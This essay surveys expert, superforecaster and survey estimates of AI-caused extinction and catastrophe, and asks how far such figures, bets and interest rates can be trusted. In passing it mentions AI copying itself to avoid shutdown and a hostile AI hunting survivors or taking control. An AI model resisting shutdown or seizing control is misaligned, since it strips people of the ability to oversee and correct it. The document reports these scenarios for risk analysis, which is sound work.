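The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. In the fourth, each team read what other teams had predicted and why. Participants could change their forecasts at every stage.

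Every participant answered the main questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection of 45 questions about nearer-term events. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says they wrote more than five million words of explanation (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

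The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. Forecasts for later dates, as far ahead as 2100, would take too long to check, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for those. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others best earned more. The organisers also paid for persuasive written arguments.

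Accounts of the tournament differ on the size of each group. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI. The two totals are probably swapped, which would mean there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and one fewer answered the question about extinction than the one about catastrophe.

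The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. The AI experts' figure was 200 times as high for 2030 but only about eight times as high for 2100, so in relative terms the two groups disagreed far more about the risk by 2030 than about the risk by 2100.

Experts in other fields were also more worried about AI than the superforecasters. The experts on nuclear and biological risks put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 2%, and 15 experts on existential risk in general put it at 4.75%, as Grace and colleagues report. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts did not change each other's views much, despite four months of discussion.

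Rodriguez and Harris report that experts gave a 6% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 from all causes combined. Superforecasters gave 1% and 9%. Both groups put the chance of extinction from non-human causes at about 0.004%. For extinction from nuclear war, the specialists gave a 0.5% chance and superforecasters about 0.07%.

The superforecasters' figures for all causes together rise steeply with time:

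| Deadline | Nuclear extinction | Extinction from non-human causes | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.001% | 0.0004% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 0.01% | 0.0014% | 0.3% |
| 2100 | 0.074% | 0.0043% | 1% |

Participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many participants doubted that advanced AI would arrive soon, and AI has since improved, probably much faster than they expected.

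In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and then estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction in the same people's tournament forecasts. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is only approximate, because the survey question did not repeat the 5,000-person definition of extinction. But it suggests that doubts about when AGI would arrive only partly explain the superforecasters' low forecasts, since most of them thought extinction was unlikely this century even assuming AGI by 2070.

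Participants thought the risk mattered even when their estimates were low. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different dangers, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

### Forecasts from 2026

LEAP's experts estimated the risk of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 under slow and rapid progress in AI up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median estimate was 2% for the slow scenario and 10% for the rapid one.

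Anyone who wants a single figure has to decide how likely each scenario is. If they were the only two possibilities, a 25% chance of rapid progress would give

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

and a 75% chance would give 8%. LEAP also has a middle scenario, which would probably fall somewhere between them.

In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts predicted what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario had best described progress by 2030. They predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. These are not quite the right numbers to use in this sum, because they are predicted shares of the panel rather than probabilities of the scenarios. The institute at first presented them as the chances of each scenario and later corrected its wording.

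The ninth survey closed on 10 June, before the Hugging Face attack and the autumn's mathematical results. The mathematical results make the mental half of the rapid scenario look more likely, but the physical half still depends on robots, which are much further behind.

The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. LEAP's experts gave slightly less than that even for rapid progress, although AI has improved greatly since 2022. For 2030, LEAP's experts gave a higher figure for rapid progress than the tournament's AI experts gave overall, 1% against 0.35%. The lower figures for 2100 do not show that experts have become less worried, because the panels have different members and only LEAP's answers assume a particular rate of progress.

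LEAP did not report a figure for extinction. The tournament's AI experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as catastrophe by 2100. If the same ratio held for LEAP's experts, they would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress. These figures are guesses, but they show why quoting the 10% as a risk of extinction would be misleading.

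Forecasters give much higher probabilities to smaller disasters. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and members of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035.

The word "catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller than the death of 10% of humanity. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the experts counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage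 to democracy or privacy, so a financial loss could qualify without killing anyone. LEAP's figure of 1% by 2030 is much lower, but its definition requires the death of 10% of humanity, or about 820 million people, which is 820 times MIT's threshold for deaths.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts' 2023 survey is the main evidence about what AI researchers in general think. It asked them several different questions, none of which was about extinction alone or the next ten years, although people often summarize the results as a 5% chance of extinction.

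AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the main question. Of those asked about AI advances in general, with no deadline, 47% put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%. With a deadline of 100 years, 41% did. When the question was about people being unable to control advanced AI, 51% did, and the median estimate was 10% instead of 5%. Failing to control AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause disaster, so its probability should be lower than that of disaster from AI advances in general. Because the versions were assigned at random, the wording probably affected the answers.

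Nearly everyone also answered a broader question, which assumed that machines could eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as in 2016 and 2022. 64% of researchers gave both extremes some chance.

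Some respondents gave probabilities far above the medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the mean answer to the general question about AI advances was 16.2%, over three times the median. Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question to people attending a talk by Soares at Harvard, but told them to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. This audience is a poor guide to wider opinion because it chose to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and the added assumption probably raised the answers too.

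In another large survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risks as their biggest worry about AI. This doesn't conflict with the estimate of a 5% chance of disaster, because someone can take a small chance of extinction seriously and still worry more about misinformation, which they can already see.

The 2023 answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* from October 2025 still described those results as coming soon. The results published so far can't show whether the advances of 2025 and 2026 have changed researchers' minds.

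### Safety leaders

The 59 people who answered before the February 2026 summit were much more pessimistic. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, but they ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more. All 59 had already chosen to work on these risks or think hard about them, so their views are not typical of AI researchers.

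The question covered every cause, so the 25% is not strictly a figure for AI. It is also not a figure for extinction. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause.

Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One would not count a future in which people as they are today had disappeared if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence. Another excluded futures in which people deliberately handed power to successors that shared many of their values. Two people could therefore expect the same future and give very different probabilities.

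These leaders' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and 73% chose a date before the end of 2035. Those who expected AGI earlier gave only slightly higher estimates of the risk, so differences in expected dates explain little of the group's disagreement about it.

### Ord's estimates

Ord's figures are his own judgements, informed by the research he reviews in the book, and he warned that any of them could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that many people cite these figures even though they come from one person who knows less about each field than a specialist does. This was one of Karger's reasons for running the tournament.

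| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered diseases | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Natural diseases | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

Ord also gives 0.1% each to climate change and other environmental damage. Other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, account for about 5 percentage points of his 16.7% total.

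Ord's broader definition could explain part of the gap on AI, because people might survive but permanently lose control. It helps less with engineered diseases, where Ord's figure is 330 times as high as the superforecasters' figure for extinction. Definitions alone could explain that gap only if nearly all of Ord's disease risk came from permanent collapses with survivors.

The superforecasters' figures for disease also came from a less thorough process. The tournament's funders worried that discussing engineered diseases in detail could spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers left that question out of the main tournament. Most participants answered it once in the survey afterwards, without team discussion.

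Ord revisited the risks in a 2024 talk. He thought the danger from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and the danger from nuclear war had risen, but he did not publish a new table.

The superforecasters think nuclear war is nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They give about a one in six chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, compared with about one in 50 for a nuclear one. One possible reason is that a hostile AI system could keep looking for survivors after a war would have ended.

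### From 2030 and 2100 to 2036 and 2126

None of the groups gave a figure for 2036 or 2126, but their answers for other dates imply an average yearly risk for each period. For example, LEAP's experts gave a 99% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe until 2030 if progress is rapid, and a 95% chance of avoiding one until 2050. The chance of getting safely from 2030 to 2050 is therefore 0.95 / 0.99, or about 96%, which leaves a risk of about 4% over 20 years, or 0.2% a year.

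The table does the same for the other forecasts. Its last two rows assume that the risk is steady within each period and that the rate for 2050 to 2100 continues until 2126.

| Period | Extinction: superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction: AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe: LEAP, slow progress | Catastrophe: LEAP, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk to 2030 | 0.00001% | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
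| Yearly risk, 2030–2050 | 0.0015% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Yearly risk, 2050–2100 | 0.007% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Total risk by 2036 | 0.009% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Total risk by 2126 | 0.6% | 4% | 2.5% | 12.5% |

The superforecasters expected the danger to keep growing after 2050. The AI experts expected the yearly risk to rise more than twentyfold after 2030 and then fall slightly. In LEAP's rapid scenario, the yearly risk is already near its highest level and halves after 2050. Believers in a time of perils would predict roughly that pattern, though the fall is far too small to make humanity safe.

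*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* makes a similar calculation for engineered pandemics that kill more than 1% of people. Forecasts from the tournament's biosecurity experts imply a yearly risk of 0.18% up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% after that. With only 14 experts, this pattern is weak evidence.

The totals for 2036 could be too low if the danger is concentrated in the early 2030s. But even if all the risk forecast between 2030 and 2050 came before the end of 2036, the AI experts' median for extinction would be only 1.1%, and LEAP's figure for a catastrophe with rapid progress would be 5%. Hubinger's estimate for extinction is at least twice LEAP's figure, although extinction requires far more deaths than a catastrophe. He may be right, but these medians don't support his estimate.

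Forecasts also differ widely in how much of the century's risk falls early. If the yearly risk were constant, the risk up to 2030 would be about a tenth of the risk up to 2100 for a forecast made in late 2022, and about a sixteenth for one made in mid-2026.

| Forecast | Risk by 2030 as a share of risk by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters, 2022 | 1 in 3,800 |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts, 2022 | 1 in 150 |
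| Nuclear extinction, superforecasters, 2022 | 1 in 74 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, superforecasters, 2022 | 1 in 11 |

LEAP's figures for catastrophe put more of the risk early, at 1 in 25 if progress is slow and 1 in 10 if it is rapid. Only the rapid scenario has more early risk than a constant rate would give. The superforecasters treated natural dangers as nearly constant, as humanity's long survival would suggest.

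A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that much of the disagreement about AI concerns when the danger will come. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the project brought together 22 people who were either very worried about AI or very sceptical of the danger. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would by then surpass people in at least 95% of economically important mental work.

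The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes also included the human population falling by at least half together with a large drop in wellbeing. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.1% to 30% partly because of this broader definition, not just the longer period.

### How much of the risk comes from AI?

AI's share of the total extinction risk grows with the length of the forecast. In the superforecasters' median forecasts, AI accounts for about 1% of the risk by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 38% by 2100. These shares are rough because the organisers asked about the total separately. The superforecasters' figures for AI, nuclear war, disease and other natural causes add up to about 0.5% by 2100, less than half of their 1% total. Some of the gap may come from causes they did not estimate separately, and medians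 do not have to add up to the total even when every cause is included.

Ord attributes 60% of existential risk to AI. For global catastrophe, where nuclear war matters more, the superforecasters attributed only about 24% of the total risk by 2100 to AI. In LEAP, AI's share was about 30% with slow progress and two-thirds with rapid progress. The institute calculated the share for each expert before taking the median, which avoids dividing one group median by another.

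A larger share of the risk for AI does not mean that the other dangers are smaller. In LEAP's rapid scenario, experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attribute 10 of those 15 percentage points to AI. If AI made nuclear war or engineered diseases more likely, the expected deaths from those dangers could rise along with AI's share.

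## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

Waiting will not settle who is right about extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that humanity dies out by 2036 and another gives 0.01%. Both think survival is much more likely than extinction, so if people are still here in 2036, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should be only about 53% confident in the second. A stronger reason to trust either forecaster has to come from things like their arguments or their record on other questions.

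### Eight weeks of argument

If forecasters disagree because they have not heard each other's best arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, in the 22-person project that Karger described, and later published the results as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Eleven participants were sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were worried experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended some of these experts, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended others.

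The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking online. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, which was still about 170 times the sceptics' estimate. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates. Misunderstanding explains little of the gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

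The groups disagreed mainly about how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. If the probability of extinction were the product of four probabilities, one for each of these questions, a 3.6-fold difference on each would be enough to produce the whole gap.

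The two groups also started with different worldviews. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. The worried group also put more trust in long theoretical arguments. One commenter on the project suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, because the historical record is evidence against them. Another agreed, but replied that an argument is probably not good enough if it doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records.

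Participants also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would change their minds about 2100. They found none that would settle much, and the answer to one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Another of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory. They gave their forecasts three years before the Hugging Face attack, so some of them might give higher numbers now.

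The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Both expected AI to surpass people at most mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many less common tasks would still need people.

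That difference in dates and the wider range of harms in the question help explain why the groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would do severe harm within 1,000 years. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the millennium, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, about 19 times their figure for an existential catastrophe by then. So they must expect most of the harm to come later, or to fall short of existential catastrophe. For a forecast to 2036, the disagreement about timing matters most.

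### The forecasters' record

We can check the 2022 tournament's forecasters on nearer events, because 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
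|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These are closer to one mistake than four, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have made them all.

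The experts did better on AI, but across all the questions they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, where the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts.

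The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long term. It found almost no correlation for any risk it examined, so accuracy on these questions does not indicate whether the superforecasters or the AI experts are closer to the truth about extinction.

The superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did, and progress has been faster than either group expected, so the superforecasters' very low figures for 2030 and 2050 deserve less weight. But the Olympiad result does not show whether people would lose control of a superintelligence, or whether it would kill them. More of the questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

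### Very small probabilities

Even with a much longer record, we could tell little about how well someone estimates tiny risks. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose two people estimate the chance of a disaster that does not happen. The one who said 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001, and the one who said one in a million gets practically none. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, but their penalties differ by only about 0.0001. Saying 60% instead of 70% for an ordinary event that happens adds 0.07 to the penalty, which is 700 times as much.

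Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider a more general case in which one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and another also knows it but never goes below 1%. A judge would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under the squared rule, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic rule, which is also common.

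The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, but almost no penalty to one who exaggerates a rare danger. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that unsure forecasters therefore have reason to report the upper end of their range. This could inflate estimates of extinction risk, though it can hardly explain a figure as high as 20%.

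### Who answers, and what they have read

Surveys can mislead if worried people are more likely to take part. If 30% of researchers are worried about extinction and they are twice as likely as others to answer, about 46% of the answers will come from worried people. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection starts before the survey, since people often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, and people who fear extinction may be drawn to forecasting. Selection can also work the other way, because someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may leave the field rather than help build it.

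The wording of a question also affects the answers. In the AI Impacts survey, the median was 5% for one version of a question and 10% for another. People with little evidence of their own may also anchor, which means starting from a number they have already seen and adjusting it slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's method for long-range questions, which rewarded people for predicting one another's answers, could make anchoring worse in future. The tournament's published medians are now the obvious starting point for such predictions.

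Anchoring may be widespread among language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers one of the AI Impacts questions about extinction or severe disempowerment, word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

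Kauk warns against treating this agreement as 241 independent judgements. The models' training data may have included the question and its published answers, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. How developers train models to behave probably also shapes their answers. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. They may understand the risk better, or they may only have learned more from the same human writing. Kauk suggests testing this by leaving published estimates out of a model's training data.

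The value of averaging many estimates depends on how far they share the same errors. If *N* estimates have errors of typical size *σ*, and the correlation between any two errors is *c*, the typical error of their average is

*σ* × √(*c* + (1 − *c*) / *N*)

The average of 241 independent estimates would have about 6% of the error of a single estimate. If the estimates' errors had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average would have about 71% of the error of a single estimate, and adding a million more models would barely reduce it. The same limit applies to averaging estimates from people who read the same books and work in the same few companies.

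### Should these numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to someone who doubts it only by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a reliable theory. Scientists can combine the two methods for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones. Neither method works for AI, so estimates of its risk rest on personal judgement.

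Freitas Groff (2023) collected sets of past events that an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction might resemble, and estimated from them that AGI is much more likely to take control than to cause human extinction. But he called the exercise rough and said it required several subjective judgements. Someone who chose different events could get a very different answer.

Some of the people who gave the best-known estimates warn that they are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, puts the risk at 10–20%. Axios lists this among estimates of "doom", but Fortune quotes him giving it as the chance that AI takes over, which need not mean extinction. He told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". He was more confident about a wider range, saying the chance of a takeover is very likely between 1%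 and 99%.

Officials may also misread the numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government should be able to explain why it restricts people's freedom, and that a guess is a weak explanation. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and forecasts of things people can check, such as AI's effects on jobs.

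Karger answers that people who make decisions already rely on forecasts without stating them (Rodriguez and Harris). A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a policy costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the extinction risk, and the loss from extinction is *V*. The policy is worth its cost if the risk is greater than

*p* = *C* / (*r* × *V*)

If *V* counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today, at $1 million each, it is $8.2 quadrillion. A $10 billion safety programme that removed 1% of the risk would then be worthwhile if the risk were above about 0.012%. Both the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the worried group's 20% exceed that threshold. A long halt to AI development that cost $100 trillion and removed half the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 2.4%, so the worried group should support it and the sceptics should oppose it.

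That supports some of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because precautions with few downsides make sense across nearly the whole range of estimates. It gives less support to their view that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. They say such restrictions would probably increase existential risk, and one reader objected that this is also a confident claim about something nobody can forecast. They anticipate this objection by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for ordinary laws but harder to defend where a mistake could be permanent.

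Giving a range may be more honest than giving a single number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two, and three sides you have not seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six, and choosing a figure in between would hide how little you know. For extinction by 2036, the range would run from a probability that the evidence supports to a higher one that it cannot rule out.

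### Betting on the end of the world

People sometimes think harder about a probability when they have money at stake. Someone who bets on extinction cannot collect if they are right, but the person who expects survival can pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then.

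The bet is weaker evidence of their beliefs than it seems. Caplan would double his money in 13 years, a return of about 5.5% a year, and he described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner commented that, apart from the publicity, it was just a loan. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He joked that he hoped to use Caplan's luck to save the world, since he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his.

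If both men could otherwise borrow or save at 2% above inflation, the terms favoured Yudkowsky only if the chance of extinction by 2030 was above about 35%. Someone who put the chance at 10% should have refused them. In 2026 Greg Colbourn accepted a similar bet, taking $250 in exchange for $500 in 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). On the same assumption, that bet makes sense only for someone who puts the chance at about 46% or more. Colbourn seems to put it that high, since *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* quotes him as expecting AGI within five years and putting the chance of doom at roughly 90% if it arrives.

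Caplan also says he has never met anyone worried about AI who was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. This is a fair challenge to people who are nearly certain of extinction, but someone who sees a 10% chance within ten years still has a 90% chance of having to repay the loan.

Bets on events that people would survive are easier to interpret. In August 2026, three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against them, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At those odds, the first side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. Both sides have risked substantial sums on their views, but the bet is about growth and is almost no evidence about extinction.

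### What interest rates can show

Interest rates reflect the saving and borrowing of far more people than will ever make such a bet. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them very rich or to kill them, because in both cases they have less reason to save. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is roughly

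*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and *γ* is 1, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for a transformed economy, would raise it to 31%.

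Real interest rates are far below that. In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate in the United States at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal range (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)). If the model is right, this is good evidence that most investors do not expect explosive growth soon.

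Interest rates are much weaker evidence about extinction. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, which would raise the interest rate for that decade by only about one percentage point. Long-term rates have risen by three or four points since the worst of the COVID-19 recession, and Halperin thinks monetary policy is the likely cause. A one-point rise because of AI would be hard to distinguish from that, and a risk as low as the superforecasters estimate would have no visible effect.

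Interest rates have also moved in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models. Long-term yields fell, in some cases by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. In a simple model, this would mean investors had lowered their yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer mattered, by about 0.1 percentage points.

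It would be strange if faster progress in AI made both of those seem less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the price of ordinary bonds changed relative to inflation-protected bonds, which is evidence that something else was happening. Both kinds of bond would be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should not alter their relative price.

In other models, interest rates can fall even if investors expect AI to transform the economy. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents a model in which the same expectations could push rates up. If rates can move either way, they are a poor measure of what investors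 believe about AI.

Extinction is especially hard for markets to price, because investors can't collect a payout after they die. An investor who became sure that everyone would die in 2034 could spend their savings, but one person's spending is too small to move world interest rates. They could instead bet that rates would rise, but they would profit only if millions of other savers came to share their fear while there was still time to enjoy the money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accepted, when they first made their argument in an online post, that low rates could mean that markets were wrong rather than that advanced AI was far away. Investors who expect rapid progress can buy shares in chip companies, and many have profited, but the shares would be no use to them if everyone died.
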